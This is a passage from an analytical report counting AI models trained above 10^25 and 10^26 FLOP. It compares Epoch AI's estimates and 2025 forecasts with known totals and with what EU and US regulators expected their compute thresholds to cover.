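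From the start of 2024 to mid-2025, developers announced nine or ten models above 10^25 FLOP every six months, slightly fewer than the two a month that Epoch AI reported for 2024. The apparent collapse after June 2025 is due to a sharp drop in published information. The three models added in late 2025 are xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and Epoch AI labels all three compute estimates speculative.

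A more recent total would have to come from Epoch AI's full database, which is offered as four files last updated between November 16 and 24, 2026. Counting with the database's yes-or-no columns for compute can miss models above 10^25 FLOP. DataHub's *API Access*, which describes a March 2026 copy, lists the columns "Estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and "Maybe over 1e25 FLOP" only in the file of frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those among the top five by training compute when they came out. Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, April 2025) would not qualify for that file.

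Filtering the file of all models by its compute column avoids that problem but misses every model without a number. Six of the 33 models on the hand-made list no longer have one in the newer benchmark table: Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Epoch AI has removed their figures without reclassifying them as small, so a purely numerical filter would produce a lower count in 2026 than in 2025. A careful count would combine the compute column with the yes-or-no columns, then use the "Base model" column to remove models that developers built by further training another model on the list.

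### How Epoch AI looks for candidates

To compile its list of 33 models, Epoch AI searched leading developers' recent releases, the top-ranked models on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly.

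To find large language models from less familiar developers, Epoch AI looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models it believed to be above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It used general tests such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, and Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. On two Chinese rankings, it used a lower cutoff and examined every model that scored above models just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B.

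This kind of search finds capable models more reliably than it finds models trained with large amounts of compute. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly designed training run might produce a model too weak to attract attention. The method was more reliable in 2023 than it is now, because few developers could then match GPT-4 with much less compute.

Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI relied on users' preferences and on what it knew about each developer's chips. It found no image generator above 10^25 FLOP. Stable Diffusion 3, its reference point, used less than 10^23 FLOP, and some of the best image models in mid-2025 came from companies that probably could not afford a training run a hundred times larger. Epoch AI also found no models above the threshold in audio, biology or game-playing.

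### How good the evidence is

The total depends heavily on how much evidence is required to count a model. The table starts with Epoch AI's high-precision estimates, then adds the groups with weaker evidence one at a time.

| Evidence accepted | Models above 10^25, mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| High-precision only | 9 |
| High- and low-precision | 23 |
| All listed models | 33 |
| All listed models, plus the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out | 55 |

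The strictest count, which requires precise compute figures, includes nine models: Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Inflection-2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra, Grok-2 and Grok-3. None comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the first to cross the threshold is Inflection-2 in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. The count gives an odd picture of the industry because it mostly captures developers that publish precise figures. Even among these nine, three are within 20 percent of the threshold, and Meta was still training Behemoth when it announced the model.

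Including the low-precision estimates adds GPT-4 and most of the other well-known models of 2023 and 2024 to the count. For most purposes, 23 is the best-supported figure for mid-2025, though it leaves out models very likely above the threshold, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The speculative group has ten members: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Several were included based on a comparison with another model whose compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI included Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google probably built it on a model at least as good as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and because Google had plenty of chips. But the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro was inferred from test scores, and Epoch AI's newer table omits it, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Google's supply of chips.

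The case that GPT-4.1 exceeded 10^25 FLOP has weakened too. Epoch AI reasoned that GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4.5 and that OpenAI had more hardware by then. Later models have beaten GPT-4.5 with far less compute, so GPT-4.1's better performance is weak evidence that it crossed the threshold. Epoch AI did not apply this reasoning to OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which it thinks are probably below 10^25 FLOP.

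### The first models above 10^26

xAI released Grok-3 on February 17, 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI identified it that May as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The original estimate, 4.6 × 10^26, came from the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Epoch AI has since lowered it to 3.5 × 10^26, which is still about 17 times its estimate for GPT-4.

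The second model on the mid-2025 list was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP based on thin evidence. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had used between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and judged that Opus 4 was almost certainly a larger run, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26, so the range alone doesn't make either side of the threshold more likely. The newer table gives no figure for Opus 4.

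GPT-4.5 has replaced Opus 4 as the second model known to have crossed 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025, ten days after Grok-3. The two estimates of its training compute are very different.

| Model | Mid-2025 list (FLOP) | Newer table (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | No figure |
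| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | Not yet released | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | Not yet released | 6.6 × 10^25 |

The old estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute came from benchmark scores. If the new one is right, the old one was too low by a factor of six, which is outside the 90 percent range of errors that Epoch AI found when it tested the method. Most of the errors in that test were overestimates. The method underestimated GPT-4.5's compute because it infers compute from performance, and GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for such a large model.

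Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the third. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI calls it the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is speculative, but it is consistent with the training cost of roughly $500 million that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. Assuming 40 percent utilisation and a chip price at which 10^26 FLOP costs $125 million, $500 million buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. This may not be an independent check, since Epoch AI could have calculated the cost from the compute.

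Grok 4 also may not count as a separate model. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok 4 are both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. If xAI made Grok 4 by further training Grok-3's base model, the two would count as one under Epoch AI's rule of counting each pre-training run once. The totals would then be 35 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

All three estimates are above 10^26 FLOP, but not by enough to be certain that the models crossed it. Epoch AI labels the estimates for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 "likely" and the one for Grok 4 "speculative". If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances of being above the threshold are about 81 percent for Grok-3, 83 percent for GPT-4.5 and 78 percent for Grok 4, so the expected number of models above it is 2.4. These chances are probably too low, because the labels can overstate the uncertainty about compute.

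### Why GPT-5 did not cross

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On the newer estimates, it used about a sixth as much. On the old estimate for GPT-4.5, the two would have been almost equal.

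The explanation is how OpenAI divided its compute between pre-training and later training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on later training. New methods for training reasoning models then made the later stages much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

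OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, as well as training data that OpenAI did not yet have. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

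Other leading models besides GPT-5 also used modest amounts of training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI observed that most of the best models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times GPT-4's compute. A list of the best models would therefore have overlapped little with a list of models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI expected the slow growth in training compute to be temporary, because developers would soon be using so much compute in the later stages of training that scaling those stages further would require larger totals.

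Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A rule that also counted the compute used to train any larger model that generated training data for GPT-5 could put it closer to 10^26 FLOP.

### The models without figures

Epoch AI's benchmark table lists many closed models released after June 2025 without a compute estimate. They amount to 18 main releases from five American companies, not counting small versions, coding versions and different settings of the same model.

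| Developer | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 |
| Meta | None | Muse Spark |

If all 18 models were above 10^25 FLOP and each came from its own pre-training run, the total for June 2026 would be 54. That is too many, because names like Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1 suggest updates to an existing model. If all 18 were updates, the total would stay at 36, which is almost certainly too few. The real number is probably between the two, but no public information shows how many new pre-training runs the 18 represent. Chinese models could add to the total, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which has no compute figure, though the earlier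 Qwen3-Max is estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A high benchmark score is no longer enough to establish that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, scores 149.7, and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, while GPT-5 used nearly seven times as much. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.6, so based on its score alone, it could be at either level. The best reason to think it is above 10^25 is that Anthropic had enough chips for a training run of that size and had probably done several before.

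### Developers, countries and open weights

Thirteen developers account for the 36 known models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Country | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | US | 6 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 |
| xAI | US | 3 |
| Meta | US | 2 |
| Inflection | US | 2 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei | China | 1 each |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
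| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

American developers made 28 of the 36, or 78 percent, and Chinese developers made five. All three models known to be above 10^26 FLOP are American. Training is less concentrated in the United States at lower compute levels. When Rahman and colleagues counted models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024, 43 of 81 were American and 19 were Chinese. They classed Google DeepMind as multinational because of its British origins, while the newer data count it as American, so the two American shares are not quite comparable.

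The country figures also depend on what Epoch AI was willing to infer about models without a numerical compute estimate. It added eight such models, all closed and American, to its mid-2025 list, including o3 and Veo 3, largely because OpenAI and Google had enough chips to train models of that size. It had less reason to make the same inference about Chinese developers, whose access to chips is more limited and harder to observe.

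Only four of the 36 models are open-weight. Three had downloadable parameters at or soon after launch: Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 that July. xAI published Grok-2's parameters a year after its release. None of the models known to be above 10^26 FLOP is open-weight. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of their 81 models above 10^23 FLOP were downloadable, and the largest of those 38 used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

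The strongest open models of 2026 with a compute estimate are below 10^25 FLOP, some only slightly. Epoch AI estimates 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cross the threshold if its true compute were just over 3 percent above Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI labels that estimate only "likely", so the model has close to even odds of belonging in the count.

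### Which way the gaps push the count

Most of the gaps make the count too low. The simplest is secrecy, since Rahman and colleagues could not tell how many large models developers had trained without announcing them. Epoch AI thinks the public usually learns of the very largest models, while smaller ones are more likely to stay hidden. If so, secrecy affects the count at 10^25 more than it did when GPT-4 was new, because the largest runs now use far more compute than that.

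Delay has the same effect on recent totals. Epoch AI runs an automated search every week and usually adds major models within two weeks of release, but adds others only during periodic literature reviews. The delay between the end of training and release is longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later, so the first crossing of 10^25 happened in 2022, although every public count dates it to 2023. A count for December 2026 omits models that developers have finished but not yet announced.

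The total of 36 could also be too high. If o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's pre-training run, and Grok 4 shares Grok-3's, counting each run once lowers the total to 33. Also removing the six models estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would lower it to 27. Some of the estimates based on benchmark scores may be too high as well. Together, these corrections are smaller than the possible addition from the 18 American releases without figures, so 36 is more likely to be too low than too high.

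The undercount is probably proportionally larger at 10^26. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent of top speed, they would perform 10^25 operations in about ten hours and 10^26 in about four days. A fifth of them running for 90 days would reach 4.4 × 10^26, close to the estimate for Grok 4. Developers also use such sites to serve customers and run experiments, so their size does not prove that any particular model crossed the threshold. But with this much hardware available, it is very likely that some developer has trained another model above 10^26 FLOP since July 2025.

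## Forecasting how many models will cross

In spring 2025, two research groups forecast how many models would pass the training-compute thresholds in the following years. One gave a central estimate of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and the other gave about 30. The known total is three. Secrecy explains part of the gap, but a statement from Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that companies also trained fewer models of this size than forecast.

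### Dividing up the world's AI compute

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, treat the question as a budgeting problem. They estimate how much computation the world will spend on AI each year, then work out how many models of each size it would pay for. Their calculation has five steps:

1. **Project total AI compute.** Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast by Romeo Dean for the "AI 2027" scenario has all AI compute growing 3.4 times a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, so growth is (6.3 + 3 × 3.4) / 4, or about 4.1 times a year.
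2. **Split off training.** They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.
3. **Set the size of the largest model.** It takes between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training compute, with lower shares more likely.
4. **Divide the training compute among model sizes.** In past years, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9 percent to those in the next tenfold band down, and so on.
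5. **Fill each band with models.** A program draws random model sizes until each band's compute runs out. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times to get a median and a 90 percent interval.

In their figures for 2023, for example, training compute totaled 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. Models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP accounted for 90 percent of the total, or 1.22 × 10^26. A typical size for that band is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1.6 × 10^25. Dividing the band's total compute by this typical size gives about eight models, compared with 11 in the database.

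The forecast totals at the end of each year are as follows, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

### Why a fixed threshold catches more models each year

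In the 2023 example, the next band down, from 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, received only 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, but its models are also ten times smaller, so that was enough for about seven models. Each tenfold band therefore holds roughly the same number of models.

A short formula gives that number. Suppose the year's training compute is T and the largest model takes a share s of it. The top band receives 0.9T, and a typical model in it uses sT/√10, so the number of models is

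n ≈ 0.9T / (sT / √10) ≈ 2.85 / s

The total T cancels out, so more compute makes the models in the top band larger but not more numerous. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run covers exactly this band, so the number of models above it stays steady. With a share of 16 percent, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives 18 models. Their full simulation gives a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

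A fixed threshold falls further behind the largest run each year, so more bands lie above it. When the largest run grows 4.1 times in a year, it moves up by 0.61 of a band, because the base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.61. With 15 models in a band, about nine more models cross the threshold than in the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^25 FLOP fit this well, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total number of models above the threshold grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, nearly doubling in 2025 and rising by 41 percent in 2028.

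The steady 14 to 16 depends on the largest model's share of each year's training compute staying in the same range. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, when GPT-4o was the largest model and used only about a tenth of the year's training compute, the simulation gives 31. If one developer trained a model far larger than anyone else's, few others would be within range. The 90 percent interval for 2028 therefore runs from 7 to 35.

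### Building up from the largest training run

Epoch AI published its forecast a month later. The forecast first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from how much the developer spends on chips, how much computing speed a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. For the start of 2025, Epoch AI assumed about $3 billion in chip spending and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's price range including servers and networking, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. Running at 40 percent of top speed, they would perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, close to the newer estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

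Epoch AI estimates the number of models from the size of the largest training run and three other inputs: the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how the remaining models have historically been distributed across smaller sizes. It then samples models from the resulting distribution and counts those above each threshold.

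It varied three of the six inputs to create three scenarios. The median scenario continues past trends, with spending on the largest training run tripling and its compute growing 4.6-fold each year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending. In the aggressive scenario, investors invest heavily in AI because they expect it to automate much of the economy.

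| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| New models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, about 10 models are above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 and about 80 at the start of 2028. Epoch AI cut its 2030 spending figures after checking whether the world could supply enough electricity for this training. The original figures were about $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one. Even after the cut, training in the median scenario would still need around 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to use.

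### What drives the two results

The two forecasts are similar for the end of 2026 but diverge afterwards. Kumar and Manning forecast 47 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2027, while Epoch AI forecasts about 80. One reason is that Kumar and Manning reduce the share of compute that goes to training in 2027, while Epoch AI assumes that the largest training run keeps growing at the same pace. Epoch AI also assumes that the number of notable models rises by 18 percent a year.

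Kumar and Manning's forecasts depend heavily on the largest model's share. In one of their examples, each tenfold band holds about five models if the share is 50 percent and 56 if it is 5 percent. Excluding a 2018 outlier, the share has ranged from about 10 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2020, when GPT-3 was the largest model. Treating low and high shares as equally likely lowers their median forecast for 2028 from 165 models above 10^25 FLOP to 137. Changing the weights on the two growth rates moves the median between 150 and 195.

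Assigning 70 to 90 percent of compute to training, as another Epoch AI model does, raises the median to 221. Kumar and Manning report identical results for a separate test in which smaller models get more of the compute, so one of the two tables is probably a copying error. A stronger version of that test gives 359 models. They ran this test because Epoch AI's database of notable models leaves out many smaller ones, and by 2028 a model of 10^25 FLOP will be small. For the same reason, they regard their medians as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

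In Epoch AI's forecast, the number of models near the largest run is the most important input at first. By 2030 it hardly matters for the 10^26 threshold, because most models above that level will have used far less compute than the largest run. By then, the total number of notable models and the spread of sizes matter more. Epoch AI found that using the spread from 2017 instead of 2010 could change the predicted count by a factor of two.

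Both groups tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning produced 24 estimates for 2020 to 2023, and the true number was within the 90 percent interval every time. But they had chosen their input ranges using data from those same years, so this is weaker support than it sounds. Epoch AI ran a stricter test by withholding later data. Its predictions of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. However, Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly in this test, so it did not check the step that derives compute from spending.

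Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so they aren't independent. A model missing from the database, or listed with the wrong compute, affects both.

### From 25 models to 2,007

Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre includes a third projection, for the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Its intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models. The low end was soon out of date, since Epoch AI had counted 30 models by April 2025.

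Erben and colleagues say only that they based the projection on Epoch AI's data, but extrapolating from a short period of rapid growth is enough to produce a range this wide. The known total rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 23 at the end of 2024. If developers kept adding 19 models a year, there would be about 55 by August 2026. If the total kept multiplying by 5.75 each year, there would be about 420. The exponential forecast is almost eight times the linear one, even before allowing for error in the fitted curve.

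Kumar and Manning's upper bound for the end of 2026 is only 119 models, because their forecast divides a limited amount of compute among the models. A curve fitted to the count alone has no such limit. Erben and colleagues warned, based on their projection, that the enforcement authorities might face hundreds of models by 2026. That is within their own range but far above the middle of Kumar and Manning's.

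### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast can be fairly compared only with a count that defines models the same way. Kumar and Manning checked their figure for 2024 against Epoch AI's hand-compiled list, so their forecast can be compared with that list and its later additions. Epoch AI's own forecast counts only new training runs, and under that rule Grok-3 and Grok 4 may count as one model.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Predicted total | Known total |
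|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 36 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 36 or more |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 3 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 3 or more |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2026 | About 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10–80 across scenarios) | 2 or 3, or more |
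| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2026 | Between 25 and 2,007 | 36 or more |

The known totals for 2026 include no models released that year, because none of the new models above either threshold has a public compute estimate. This omission could account for most of the difference at 10^25 FLOP. Another 15 models would bring the total to 51, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval, and American companies alone made 18 main releases without a compute figure between July 2025 and June 2026. Reaching the median of 77 would take 41 models beyond the known 36, which is much less likely.

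Missing figures do not so easily explain why the forecasts at 10^26 were too high. If all 18 releases had been new training runs above that level, the total in June 2026 would have been 21, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. But several of the 18 were probably updates to existing models, and new evidence indicates that many were below 10^26.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement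 learning.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of model sizes, guessed that the Fable and Mythos models and probably Opus 5.5 were above 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. He had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, so the statement surprised him. The statement also casts doubt on Epoch AI's old estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, since later and better models apparently needed less. It does not affect the count at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a model well below 10^26 can still be above 10^25.

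Epoch AI's median forecast therefore looks too high for 2026, and the true number may be nearer its conservative scenario of about 10. Reaching Kumar and Manning's lower bound of 12 would require nine more models, which other companies could still release. The projection by Erben and colleagues is correct so far, but almost any outcome would have matched it.

The number of models near the largest run was also low. Seven models announced in 2025 have had compute estimates within a factor of ten of the largest run at the time: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for that year was 14, with an interval of 7 to 25. Some of these compute estimates are doubtful and other models have none, so the real number could be higher or lower than seven.

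### Why fewer models crossed 10^26

In September 2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020 (90 percent interval four to six), or by a factor of about 10,000 among the five largest. If the largest run had grown 4.6 times a year from Grok-3, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, it would have reached about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, about 11 times Grok 4's compute. At about 15 models per tenfold band of compute, a largest run ten times smaller than expected means about 15 fewer models crossing a fixed threshold in a year.

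There may be larger training runs that nobody outside the companies knows about. The long-run growth rate of five times a year cannot show whether growth has slowed recently, because rapid growth in earlier years can hide a slowdown and no compute figures are available for the newest closed models.

A shortage of chips does not explain the slowdown. The forecasters were roughly right about the hardware, but they overestimated how much of it companies would use for a single model. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, somewhat less than the 4.1 that Kumar and Manning assumed. Using 3.3 for 2025 and 2026 would lower their total above 10^25 by only about four models. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of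 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, it could perform 4.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, close to what the median scenario implies for the largest run.

Kumar and Manning's assumption that 40 percent of all AI compute goes to training released models looks too high. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies also use compute to serve customers, so final training runs take up an even smaller share of their total. If the share fell from 40 to 10 percent and nothing else changed, the largest run would be a quarter of the size and about nine fewer models would cross a fixed threshold each year.

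Transformer explains that companies made this choice because researchers run many experiments to find the best training method before they commit to a long and expensive run, and the improved methods get more out of each operation. Relying on size alone looked risky after Grok 4, which xAI pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but which observers did not judge markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

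Forecasters may soon be able to replace some of these assumptions with data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### Prospects for 2028

The 2025 forecasts for 2028 could still prove right if companies start using their new data centres for much larger runs. Nesov guesses that a pre-training run Anthropic has delayed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4. A few runs of that size would bring the compute used in the largest known runs closer to its earlier trend. Smaller developers would then need time to catch up before the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rose as quickly as the forecasters expected.

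Slower growth in training compute could hold down the number of models that cross a threshold. Epoch AI calculates that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, growth of five times a year would fall to about 2.9 times a year, unless developers compensated, for example by using more chips at once.

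The other is deliberate restraint. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss data and discussed the idea's drawbacks (Kaplan 2026). Such a limit would restrict how good a model becomes in pre-training, however many operations that takes, so it could prevent some large runs. Neither of the 2025 forecasts includes this possibility.

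## What regulators expected to cover and what they cover

Officials predicted what their thresholds would cover much less precisely than the forecasters did, and they predicted the number of companies rather than models. The European Commission expected a handful of companies and the US Commerce Department expected no more than 15. The public evidence is consistent with both predictions. But no government appears to have published a count of the models above its threshold or a list of their developers, so outsiders have to work out the coverage themselves.

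| Regime | Official expectation | Publicly known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | "A handful of companies" | No official count; 13 developers worldwide in Epoch AI's data |
| US executive order, 10^26 | Between zero and 15 companies, including owners of large computing clusters | Revoked four weeks before the first known model above the threshold |
| California, 10^26 | No number; the law aims to spare smaller companies | In force; no official count |
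| New York, 10^26 | No number; "the biggest developers" | Registration open; no names published |
| Illinois, 10^26 | No number | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### A handful of companies, many models

In late 2024 the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, and added that this might change. Its later statements are no more exact. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, came out in July 2025, and the Commission described its safety and security chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". That month, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models the rules would cover, but did not separate models with systemic risk from other general-purpose models.

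By the end of 2024, Epoch AI's data included 23 models above 10^25 FLOP from 11 developers, but the Act applies only to models supplied in the EU. Zhipu, ByteDance and Aramco had built theirs mainly for their home markets, and Inflection had largely stopped competing after Microsoft hired most of its staff that March. That leaves seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nvidia), so the Commission's description of a handful was fair.

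It was a poor guide to the number of models, though. Between the end of 2023 and June 2026, the number of known models above the threshold rose from 4 to 36, while the number of developers rose from 3 to 13. OpenAI made nine of the 36 models. Only two of the developers, Huawei and Alibaba, first crossed the threshold after 2024. Training a first model above the threshold takes a lot of money and many chips, but a company that has both tends to train another large model soon afterwards.

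The difference matters to the AI Office because developers must notify it of each model separately. If the seven companies each trained three new models above the threshold in a year, the office would receive 21 notifications from them.

### The list that the Act requires

The European Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires, and the article sets no date for the first version. The Commission's page for the article, which includes the amendments of July 2026, does not link to a list. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not give the models' names or number either. It mentions a list of more than 180 organisations, but these signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

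The AI Office must have its own working list of models with systemic risk, since its August 2026 requests for information put extra questions to the developers of such models. It had also spent the previous year receiving information from developers and discussing their safety practices with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission has not revealed how many models developers have reported to it. The Act allows it to protect trade secrets, which could justify leaving a model still in training off a public list, but is a weaker reason for omitting products that millions of people already use.

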